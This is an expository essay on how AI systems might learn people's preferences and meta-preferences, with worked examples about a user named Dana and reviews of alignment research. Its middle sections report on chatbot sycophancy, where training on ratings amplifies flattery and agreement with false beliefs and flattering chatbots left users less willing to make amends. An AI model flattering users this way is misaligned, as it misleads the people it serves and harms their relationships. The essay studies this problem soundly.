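Noisy rationality works well when people's mistakes are random. If Dana sometimes taps the wrong icon, she will err about equally often in each direction, and a long record will show what she meant to do. In the forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong lists cases that do not fit the model of true preferences plus noise.

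People procrastinate although they would generally prefer to get on with the task. This error always goes the same way, so a longer record of behaviour makes it look more like a preference. People can also be prejudiced without wanting to be, and often without realising it. A manager may favour certain applicants so consistently that none of his choices looks like a mistake, but the pattern is a fault by his own standards because he would disown it.

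Other items on the list concern change over time. Young people may not want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old, and people tend to take on the preferences of their group. Watching someone for longer makes these cases harder to resolve. At seventy, she may act contentedly on tastes that would have appalled her at twenty, and her later behaviour shows no sign of a conflict. An addict may now prefer to remain addicted, although he would have preferred never to start if he had never tried the drug. It is hard to say which preference is the true one and which is noise.

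Armstrong also includes people who want to hold or keep certain beliefs, such as religious ones, and the general tension between what people say they want and what they choose. He discusses this tension in connection with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine assists a person who is assumed to know her own reward function. When her words and choices conflict, the machine could take either as the truth, and he sees nothing in the design that favours one.

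Researchers can deal with some of these errors one at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann mention existing learning systems that infer a particular bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, together with the person's preferences. This is progress for procrastination, where most people agree there is an error. But somebody has to decide which patterns to treat as biases. Armstrong proposes using the person's higher-order preferences to decide, which requires the machine to already have some way of finding out what they are.

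### A user with an impulsive and a reflective system

One way to supply an assumption is to say that a person has two parts and that one of them is right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, do this for users of online platforms. They imagine a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, assuming that the guest loves crisps, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. They assume that the platform, like the host, wants only to make people happy, so that any harm comes from misunderstanding users and not from greed.

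In their model, a user sees one item after another. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. System 2 looks ahead. It gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are:

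session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part containing q covers the items system 2 wants, and the part containing p covers the items the user watches after system 2 has had enough.

Let v be 2 and W be 1, and compare two invented video feeds. On the first, q is 0.9 and p is zero. Dana watches ten videos on average, is glad of all of them, and gains 10 points. On the second, q is 5/6 and p is 0.8. She again averages ten videos, but she is glad of only six and watches the other four while failing to stop, so she gains 6 − 4 = 2 points. The company sees sessions averaging ten videos in both cases.

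Suppose the company makes the worse feed a little harder to put down, raising p to 6/7. Sessions grow to 12 videos, which looks like success, but Dana's gain falls to zero. If p rises any further, system 2 expects to lose by opening the app, and she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also recognize that videos that are harder to put down may be more enjoyable to system 2, in which case longer sessions can mean happier users, up to a point.

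This model describes Dana better than noisy rationality does, and it shows how a well-meaning company could make her evenings worse. But Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume, rather than show, that the preferences of system 2, the reflective system, are the person's actual ones. That normative assumption is usually sensible, though Huckleberry Finn's reflective system would have handed Jim over.

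The model also lacks a meta-preference of the kind Dana has. Both systems have preferences about videos, but neither has a preference about the other, except that System 2 has a reason to want a lower p, which wastes less time. On an evening when Dana has nothing better to do, W is zero, so the last term of the utility formula disappears and being unable to stop does not lower her utility. If she still wishes that evening that the videos did not attract her, the model does not represent that wish.

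### What a rating adds up

Ratings look more promising than viewing records because comparing two chatbot answers at least requires a judgement, but that judgement may depend on how long the person thinks.

Suppose Dana often tells a chatbot that she has skipped practice again. It drafts two replies, one saying that she deserves a rest and one pointing out that this is the fourth time this week, and she clicks on the better one. On 60 per cent of occasions she clicks at once, and likes the flattering reply more by 2 points. On the other 40 per cent she thinks it over, and approves of the candid reply more by 2 points. By the usual formula, the flattering reply wins 88 per cent of her quick clicks and 12 per cent of her considered ones, which comes to 57.6 per cent overall. (All these numbers are invented except those that follow from the formula.) A program that learns one score for each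 reply will put the flattering one ahead by

ln(0.576 / 0.424) = 0.31

The program has averaged how much Dana likes flattery in the moment with how much she approves of it on reflection, and nobody can recover either from the average. Someone who always liked flattery slightly, and never had second thoughts, would produce the same score as Dana.

Further training then turns a small lead into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot on such scores. In its idealised form, the training multiplies the probability of each reply by e raised to β times its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. β represents how hard the developers push for high scores. If Dana's chatbot started by giving the two replies equally often, a β of 10 would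 make it give the flattering one about 96 per cent of the time. She would see the candid reply only about 4 per cent of the time, although she approved of it in more than two-fifths of her clicks.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available scoring programs gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot draft several replies and kept the one with the highest score, drafting more replies led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others. So training on ratings can reduce flattery as well as increase it, because it exaggerates whatever lean the scores already have. On most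 of these questions, the scores leaned towards the truth.

They also conjecture that the lean towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the replies, as Dana does, than when a stranger does. One reason is that a stranger may not share the writer's misconceptions. But a stranger would not know what Dana wishes she wanted, so using strangers as raters might reduce the flattery without recovering her considered view.

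*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no number of comparisons can remove the problem, because asking which response is better reduces many considerations to a single choice. This is right about that one question, but ratings may still help, because people give different answers when asked separately what they actually want and what they ideally want. Asking Dana both questions might therefore separate her two reactions, which more comparisons will not do.

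### Answers that flatter

Several experiments have tested whether people give high ratings to flattery that is bad for them. The largest body of evidence is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contained two of the three, so the papers are not independent evidence.

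In the first comparison, 11 chatbots tested in 2025 endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody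 else's dispute, and flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 per cent.

Training a chatbot on these ratings would make it more flattering. The preprint describes current training as "momentary preference optimization", and the phrase suits the experiment, in which people gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended. But the flattering chatbot was compared only with one that told people off, not with a neutral one, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of scolding more than a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that people often took "neutral" answers as approval anyway.

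The high ratings may also reflect people's considered values rather than impulse. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so some of them may have cared a great deal about honest advice and mistakenly thought they were getting it. Nobody asked participants whether they wished they liked agreement less, so the experiments show a conflict between people's ratings and their relationships, not between two levels of preference.

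In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found, more reassuringly, that consulting a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted the chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people apparently moved away from their leanings because it also told them things they had not considered. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the opposite.

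A version instructed to be even more sycophantic weakened this benefit, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the results from Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattery with disapproval, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared two degrees of flattery. People may like some agreement but grow suspicious of more. The subject probably matters too, since someone who wants help with a forecast has less reason to want a chatbot on her side than someone who has fallen out with her sister. Dana is asking about her own conduct, so the experiment on personal conflicts is the closer match.

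### Learning from what people write

Someone might object that this argument underestimates modern systems. Before a chatbot is trained on anybody's ratings, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and people write a great deal about wanting things they wish they did not want. A system that can complete the sentence "I hate how much I love this app" has evidence that a record of how someone spends their evenings does not contain.

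The theorem applies to writing as well, because typing is behaviour. A planner that makes Dana type the opposite of what she wishes fits her messages as well as a sincere one does. The reply works better as a way to supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that go beyond what they have observed. Their writing is full of judgements that rest on those assumptions, so a system that predicts the writing well has probably learned many of them. Developers still have to decide to rely on these assumptions, which seems reasonable.

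It helps a good deal in ruling out the less plausible explanations. Hardly anyone writes as though people wanted unwashed dishes or usually chose what they liked less, so the explanation that Dana is contrary would drop out. More importantly, language can express her wish, which all three accounts of her evenings left out.

Writing helps less where people disagree, as they might about noisy Dana and biased Dana. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions also affects what people say about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore doubt that a machine could simply adopt a person's own account of where she is irrational.

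What people write in general also differs from what Dana wants. People who regret an evening on their phones probably write about it more often than people who enjoyed one. A system that relied on such writing might assume that Dana wants to cut down before she has said anything about it, and might wrongly assume the same of her neighbour. Her own messages are better evidence, though they have the same weaknesses as her survey answers.

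Finally, a system can describe a wish without acting on it. A chatbot might describe Dana's conflict very well if she asked. If its developers then trained it on her clicks, it could still tell her, 96 times out of 100, that she deserved the rest.

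## What must a preference-learning system represent?

A chatbot can describe Dana's conflict well and still flatter her, because the score used to train it doesn't represent the conflict. To do better, a system would have to calculate its scores from a record of more than which reply she clicked. The example of a crossword shows what that record needs to contain.

### A finished crossword

Suppose Dana does a crossword on the train every morning, and that a grid she solves herself gives her 10 points of satisfaction, while one an assistant fills in gives her 1. A learning system watches her for a month, scores each finished grid, and correctly learns that hers are worth 10. If it then starts helping her, it will fill in the next grid itself, predicting 10 points when she will get only 1.

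Showing the system both kinds of morning doesn't solve the problem. A crossword has one correct solution, so Dana's completed grid looks exactly like the assistant's, and any rule for scoring grids must give both the same number. If the system has seen equally many of each, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average, 5.5, which is 4.5 too low for her grids and 4.5 too high for the assistant's. The assistant still has no reason to leave the puzzle alone.

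The system can get both numbers right if it records who wrote each letter. If h is the share of the letters that Dana wrote, the score

1 + 9h

is 10 when she did everything and 1 when she did nothing. It also implies that a grid they shared equally is worth 5.5, which may be wrong. She might feel that a single donated letter spoils the puzzle, or that a nudge on the last clue costs her nothing. But a system that keeps this record can find out which is true, and a system that keeps only finished grids can't. The Lego experiments suggest that differences of this kind really do affect what people choose.

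### Preferences that need a memory

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty in a general form. It usually assumes that the value of a sequence of events is a sum,

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s is the situation at each step, a is the action and R is the number of points. Each term depends only on the current situation and action. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this works only if the description of each situation already includes everything relevant that happened earlier, a requirement that David Abel and colleagues stated formally in 2021. Without that information, a designer can't easily express preferences that stretch over time, such as wanting to keep a promise.

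Some simple preferences can't be expressed this way. Suppose Dana practises on two evenings and can play either a prelude or a waltz each time. She doesn't mind which, but she wants to play the same piece both times. The system's description of the second evening leaves out what she played on the first. Let p₁ and w₁ be the points for the prelude and the waltz on the first evening, and p₂ and w₂ the points on the second.

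She prefers playing the prelude on both evenings to playing the prelude and then the waltz, so p₁ + p₂ > p₁ + w₂, and therefore p₂ > w₂. She also prefers playing the waltz on both evenings to playing the waltz and then the prelude, so w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + p₂, and therefore w₂ > p₂. No numbers satisfy both conditions. The contradiction disappears if the description of the second evening includes the piece she played on the first.

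If a designer tried to avoid using memory in the crossword by awarding points whenever Dana writes a letter, Dana would earn more by rubbing letters out and writing them in again, much as the delivery van could collect reward by driving in and out of the depot. One remedy is to remember which squares she has already filled.

Reward machines provide this kind of memory. A reward machine is a short list of stages with rules for moving between them, and the current stage determines how many points an event earns. An unfinished crossword needs two stages, "all her own work" and "helped". The machine starts in the first and moves to the second if the assistant writes a letter. It then stays there, even if Dana rubs the letter out. Completing the grid earns 10 points from the first stage and 1 point from the second. The stage records what matters about the morning, so the system doesn't have to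 store all of it. Once the designer adds the stage to the description of the situation, the ordinary sum of points works again.

Temporal logic is another way to include the past. It states conditions on a whole sequence of events, using terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a designer could require that the grid is eventually full and that the assistant writes nothing until Dana asks for help. Researchers can set up both tools so that a system learns them from people's behaviour.

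People judge sequences of actions as well as single moments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. The most common criterion was whether it stayed on its own plot, which can be checked at any single moment. But some people cared whether it collected rubbish before it picked apples, which a picture of the final scene would not show.

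Recording history also brings back the problem that, with very detailed outcomes, some utility function will fit almost any behaviour. Even twenty yes-or-no facts about how Dana completed a crossword allow more than a million histories of the same grid. The designer has to choose which facts to record, and so needs some idea of what Dana might care about before the system starts to learn.

### What a complete log leaves out

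A log could record every letter Dana wrote in the crossword without recording how she felt about wanting to write it. Two passengers might both solve every crossword themselves, at the same pace, and always refuse help. One is glad to be like this, but the other would rather be reading her novel and wishes unfinished grids didn't bother her. The same reward machine fits both, so an assistant that relied on it would treat them alike and might offer each a second puzzle.

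The log could also include remarks such as "I wish I could leave these alone", which would give the system evidence of the wish. Because the wish is about her liking for finished grids, the system would need to record the liking and her attitude towards it separately.

Merging the two entries would lose information, just as averaging Dana's quick and considered clicks did. Suppose the system lowered the value of a solved crossword from 10 to 6 to allow for the wish. It could then no longer distinguish between the passenger who feels nagged, and might want help caring less about crosswords, and one who finds them mildly pleasant and needs no such help. A system that stored only the total also couldn't work out how much the wish should count against the liking.

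### Preferences in place of values

Few systems keep separate entries of this kind, because AI researchers usually treat preferences as the basic facts about what someone wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this approach "preferentist". The approach assumes that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rationality consists of doing so, and that an AI system should satisfy either one person's preferences or some aggregate of everyone's.

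The paper's main objection to this picture of people is that preferences are "thin", meaning that they rank one option above another without showing why. So nobody could tell from Dana's and her neighbour's rankings that the two would disagree about a piano course on a tablet.

A single number also can't show that a person is unable to compare two options. Dana, for example, may be unable to compare a dull evening without the pull of the videos to an amusing evening with it. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she still couldn't choose after the salary abroad rose slightly, she can't have thought the two options equally good, because the raise would then have decided the matter.

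Instead, the paper proposes modelling decisions in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, then works out as far as she can how those values trade off, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. Some of the evaluations are themselves complicated. To judge whether an assistant was helpful, for instance, she has to work out what the person it was assisting was trying to do. Filling in the grid helps a passenger who needs the solution for a competition, but not one who wanted to solve it herself.

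This model shows when values conflict, which a single score does not. It could include Dana's feelings about her own tastes as one of the evaluations, but it doesn't have to. The paper covers many topics briefly, so it is better read as a research agenda than as proof that richer models would predict people's choices more accurately.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how common the preferentist approach is in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, and 9 per cent started from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent.

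These figures describe one part of the field. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI systems on human feedback, and chose from papers published up to 2024 that cited them. Work that builds on such training will naturally use preferences and rewards, and a search that began with philosophy papers would probably have found less of both.

Some of the judgements are also less reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that pairs of readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent. Agreement was about 85 per cent on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined values, and only 53 per cent on whether its idea of values was thin or thick. Their finding that 66 per cent of papers had a thin idea of values therefore deserves little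 weight.

A paper that compares two training methods may not need to define values. The readers had no question to answer about meta-preferences, so the review doesn't show how many papers considered them.

### Recording why something matters

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objected that utility functions treat preferences as black boxes and so handle higher-order preferences poorly, such as an addict's desire not to desire a drug. He also described a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. A system that learned from these choices would infer that the children prefer fewer treats.

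A black box is no better at extending a preference to new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, which would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Someone who knew only that people favoured the old rule could not have predicted this, but knowing what landowners wanted from it might have been enough, because planes high overhead took almost nothing from them.

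Sotala suggests that a person's values are concepts that her brain has formed from situations in which she was rewarded, and that she has come to value for their own sake. The concepts carry positive or negative feelings, which vary with context. He supports this with research on emotion and with a program that learned to play Atari games. The program represented game positions as similar when they had similar prospects of reward, even if they looked different on screen.

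His account would let a system store Dana's feelings about being drawn to videos separately from her feelings about the videos. He also suggests, tentatively, that a value learner should give more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. That would help someone who scrolls without enjoying it, but Dana enjoys the videos and finds practising tedious. A learner that followed her liking would rank the videos above practising, against her wish.

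Most later systems learned from comparisons and clicks instead, as the review by Smart and colleagues illustrates. But the problem of new circumstances has become more pressing now that AI systems can affect more of people's lives. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. People can predict this about a stranger because they know scorpions threaten other things the stranger values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could do the same if it inferred values from other values as well as from behaviour.

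In his proposal, an outcome's value is what it is worth in itself plus what it contributes to other outcomes. The simple version of his formula amounts to

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and each x is another outcome that the person believes o makes more or less likely. Suppose an hour of scales is worth −1 to Dana in itself, because it is tedious. A steady left hand is worth 6 more to her than an unsteady one, and she thinks the hour raises her chance of getting it from 20 to 70 per cent. The hour is therefore worth −1 + 6 × 0.5 = 2 to her overall.

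A utility function could record the 2 but not how it arose. If Dana came to believe that scales do nothing for her left hand, a system that had stored the parts would lower their value to −1 and stop suggesting them. It could also predict that she would welcome an exercise that was new to her if she believed it steadied the hand just as well and was less dull. A system that had stored only the 2 could do neither.

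This is a hierarchy of means and ends, which de Font-Reaulx supports with an argument but no experiment. The formula can still accommodate part of Dana's wish. If "being drawn to videos" is an outcome with a negative value of its own, then a month without videos gains value because it makes that outcome less likely. But the system would have to learn that negative value in some other way, since nothing more basic explains it. The same goes for solving the crossword herself. Writing in the answers is part of what solving it means, not a cause of having solved it that a system could discover from its effects.

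### Values by interview

Asking is the most direct way to learn what someone values for its own sake, but people often answer with slogans. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to avoid this by asking what people pay attention to when they choose. They define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. In their example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

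They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do as she considers an abortion. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should attend to in its reply, and wrote up the answer as a "values card", a title with a short list of things to look for. For the girl's question, a card might include whether the reply helps her find people with more life experience to talk to. The interviewer produced a card with 97 per cent of participants, including some who began by saying "Abortion is murder".

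The researchers then linked the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from choosing by one value to choosing by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers defined a wiser value as one that makes the old value unnecessary in that context, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it against something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added the link to a "moral graph", which ended up with 85 values and 100 links. They used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. A value gains more from being judged wiser than another value if that other value is itself highly ranked.

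About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. When participants saw where their own value had ended up in the graph, along with one neighbour that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. That acceptance is impressive for questions as divisive as abortion, but it doesn't show that the values at the top of the graph are wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases may have influenced the votes.

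Participants endorsed cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own question, 38.3 per cent of the time against 38.2. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values apply to new situations. It might also mean that many cards are general enough to suit almost any question, which would make them less useful as guidance.

Judgements about wisdom are closer to meta-preferences than ratings of replies are, because they rank ways of choosing and not just the things chosen. They resemble Sen's rankings of rankings, except that participants judge a character in a story, and can agree that the character became wiser without wishing to change in the same way. To use the method for Dana, an interviewer would have to ask about her own change from one way of choosing her evenings to another.

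When the paper appeared, the researchers had not finished training a model on a moral graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer talking to such a model. The approach later grew into a larger research programme. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another, without prescribing which values people should hold.

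Proponents of thick models reject plain text as well as preferences as a way to represent values. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. All three could count as "helpful", and the developer can't tell whether the chatbot will interpret the word the same way next time. A thick model would specify how helping relates to learning and honesty.

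Edelman and colleagues also doubt that meta-preferences can repair the preferentist approach. They argue that researchers have to bring in outside ideas about authenticity or flourishing to decide which preferences reflect what someone really values. They are right that someone has to decide when a meta-preference is informed and free of pressure. But a system can record that Dana wishes she didn't want the videos before anyone decides how much weight to give that wish.

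The approach Edelman and colleagues propose could have the opposite fault. They want models to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for connection with friends. If the model discards the tastes, it also discards Dana's enjoyment, which seems to be some reason to let her watch. It also can't represent her wish, because the wish is about a taste. A thick model would have to record her taste for videos and label it as a taste. It is hard to say how well that would work, since they describe such models as "still mostly theoretical".

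### A score from a conversation

Blair and colleagues tested a richer method against simpler ones. In their system, a person explains what is right or wrong with each of a few examples of a machine's behaviour. The system then uses GPT-3.5, a language model, to guess which features she is relying on, suggest others she might consider, and generate questions about whether they matter to her. After the conversation, GPT-3.5 evaluates new examples on her behalf, using the whole transcript as input.

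In one study, people judged whether the apple picker was respectful. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. The researchers compared their system with small neural networks that learned from up to 30 yes-or-no labels per person, and with the same language model without the reflective questions. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

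| What judged the new cases | Respect, 21 people | Driving, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective questions | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without them | 59% | 53% |
| Small network, one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network, everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The reflective questions improved accuracy by 9 percentage points for respect and 12 for driving. The driving figure is uncertain because so few people took part, and the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. For respect, pooling everyone's labels did no better than guessing. People meant different things by the word. The researchers found 12 criteria in the conversations, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

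Some of the improvement may have come from the conversation changing people's minds. Participants labelled the test cases after they had talked to the system, and several said that its suggestions had altered their idea of respect. A model that had read the conversation would have an advantage in predicting labels that the conversation had helped shape. Researchers could separate the two effects by having one group label the cases before the conversation and another group after it.

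The method could suit Dana, whose considered judgements differ from her quick clicks. But it still scores behaviour. If she explained that she likes the videos and wishes she didn't, the transcript would contain both facts, but the score would combine them in a way nobody had specified.

### What a single score is good for

The driving study is also good evidence for simple scores. A small network with 30 labels from one person beat the reflective conversation by 14 percentage points. People also took less time to label 50 cases (about 12 minutes) than to complete the conversation (about 18 minutes).

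Richer methods also take more time and computation. Dana can click in a second, and a company can collect millions of clicks. The interviews for the moral graph typically took 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) per person. Blair and colleagues warn that consulting a language model for every score could become too expensive when training requires many scores.

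An assistant can do only one thing at a time, so it also needs a way to compare its options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, despite its criticisms, grants that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A long list of Dana's past comparisons would take up more space and give little guidance about a choice she had never faced. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise intend their moral graph to yield something that training can optimise, for example by having people or a language model rate how well each reply follows the relevant value.

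However, the small network did so well on the driving dilemmas partly because the researchers had described each one to it in 26 numbers, so they had already decided much of what to represent. When a network had to learn from pictures of the same scenes, its accuracy with one person's labels fell from 79 to 67 per cent. In the crossword, too, a simple formula was enough once the record showed who had written each letter. A single score can be a good output if the system calculates it from the right facts.

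Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise that scores each value separately and combines the scores only at the last step. People compare two sequences of behaviour, both overall and on each value. The system learns one reward function per value, groups people with similar priorities, and gives each group a set of weights for combining the rewards.

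In an invented example, an evening of videos scores 8 for fun and 0 for mastery, and an evening of practice scores 2 and 7. If Dana's choices imply weights of 0.6 for fun and 0.4 for mastery, videos total 4.8 and practice 4.0. With the weights reversed, videos total 3.2 and practice 5.0. A designer could add a second set of weights for the priorities Dana would like to act on. Her wish to enjoy the videos less would need a separate entry, because it concerns their fun score of 8, not the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent neither, because they give each person only her group's weights.

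Their method also has two of the problems described above. Each reward is a sum over separate moments, so the system can't learn from comparing whole sequences that Dana wants to play the same piece twice unless the description of each moment includes the past. They also assume that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. That may be true in medicine, their example, but the apple pickers' judges disagreed about what respect means.

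An assistant that suggests what Dana might do tonight may need only one number per suggestion, as long as it keeps the facts it used to calculate that number. If she stops choosing videos next spring, she may have lost her taste for them, or she may still long for them every evening but be resisting. The score for videos could fall by the same amount in both cases, but she would want different help.

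## How can preferences and meta-preferences be combined?

An assistant that stores Dana's taste for videos and her wish to lose it as separate facts still has to suggest one thing for tonight. It needs a synthesis, a way of combining her conflicting preferences and meta-preferences into one guide to action. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that what a person wants can't be inferred from behaviour alone, published a research agenda for producing such a synthesis. His procedure starts with a person's passing thoughts and ends with a utility function.

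### From passing thoughts to one set of numbers

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's mental model of a situation, between two possibilities that differ in one respect. When Dana thinks "this would be more fun with my sister here", she compares the same evening with and without her sister and leaves everything else out. The weight of a partial preference is how strongly the person holds it.

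The proof covers only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning preferences from thoughts. But somebody has to decide that these thoughts count as wanting, and Armstrong accepts that this is a normative assumption. A system also has to work out what the thoughts are about, and he suggests using prediction to do this. If some pattern in Dana's brain reliably occurs when her sister is in the room, the system can treat the pattern as standing for her sister. Without this detailed knowledge of her brain, it would have to rely on psychology and on what she says when she has no reason to lie.

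People have very few preferences in mind at any moment. While Dana looks for her keys, she isn't thinking about music or politics, though she could give an opinion on either. Armstrong therefore includes the preferences she would form if something prompted her. *One-step hypothetical preferences* limits the prompt to something short, such as a friend's question or an email, and requires it to be the first in perhaps a week. The prompt can raise a subject she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but it can't be a long speech that talks her into a new outlook. Nobody could ask her every possible question, so the system would estimate her answers.

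Those answers would depend on the wording. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the proposal, Armstrong imagines someone with no opinion about liposuction. The person turns against it if they first hear it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if they first hear that efficient people use it to "optimise". Armstrong's solution is to average over the ways a person might naturally form an opinion.

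Real questions also change the preferences they measure. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, estimates that after only one or two questions about a violin, a person's attitude to it would change and taint her later answers. A commenter wondered whether the early answers were the tainted ones, since people usually think longer before giving later ones. Dana's fifth answer is better than her first if the questions reminded her of something, and worse if they steered her towards an answer. The one-step rule excludes both kinds of change, so it protects her from manipulation but loses some of her considered judgement.

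The system then groups similar comparisons, extends them to new situations and fits numbers to them. Armstrong first planned to turn each comparison into a small utility function and add these up, but in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* he explains that this fails. Suppose Dana prefers a waltz to a prelude, and the prelude to both a march and a study. If each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one, the waltz scores 1 and the prelude scores 2 − 1 = 1. They tie, even though she prefers the waltz. His replacement fits all the numbers at once, so conflicting comparisons produce a compromise. If she directly rates the waltz 5 points above the march, but her other answers imply a gap of 3, the fitted gap falls in between.

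Armstrong's procedure also corrects mistakes of fact. If Dana wants to learn the piece only because she thinks her colleagues will admire her for it, the system records a wish for admiration. It would steer her away from the piece if her colleagues dislike piano music.

He aims for a utility function because he expects one to stay stable when a system modifies itself, and because it is easy to transfer between systems or situations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes the wider assumption that people and machines ought to maximise expected utility. If they don't have to, an incomplete guide to a person's preferences might be good enough, as long as the assistant had some way to choose in cases the guide doesn't cover.

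### How much should an endorsement count?

In Armstrong's procedure, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes the system as sorting preferences by level and working from the top down. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower one. Armstrong says that a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

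How far a weight should move is harder to say. Suppose videos weigh 6 for Dana and the piano weighs 4. After adding up everything she thinks about her own tastes, her net endorsement is −2 for videos and +1 for the piano. (All these numbers are invented.) If each point of endorsement changes a weight by a fixed percentage, the result depends on the percentage:

| Change per point of endorsement | Videos | Piano | What the assistant suggests |
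|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 | Piano |
| 12.5% | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 | 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 | Either |
| 10% | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 | Videos |

This percentage sets how much one level counts relative to the other. The four numbers about Dana don't determine it, because two people could share all four and still differ about how much their approval should count.

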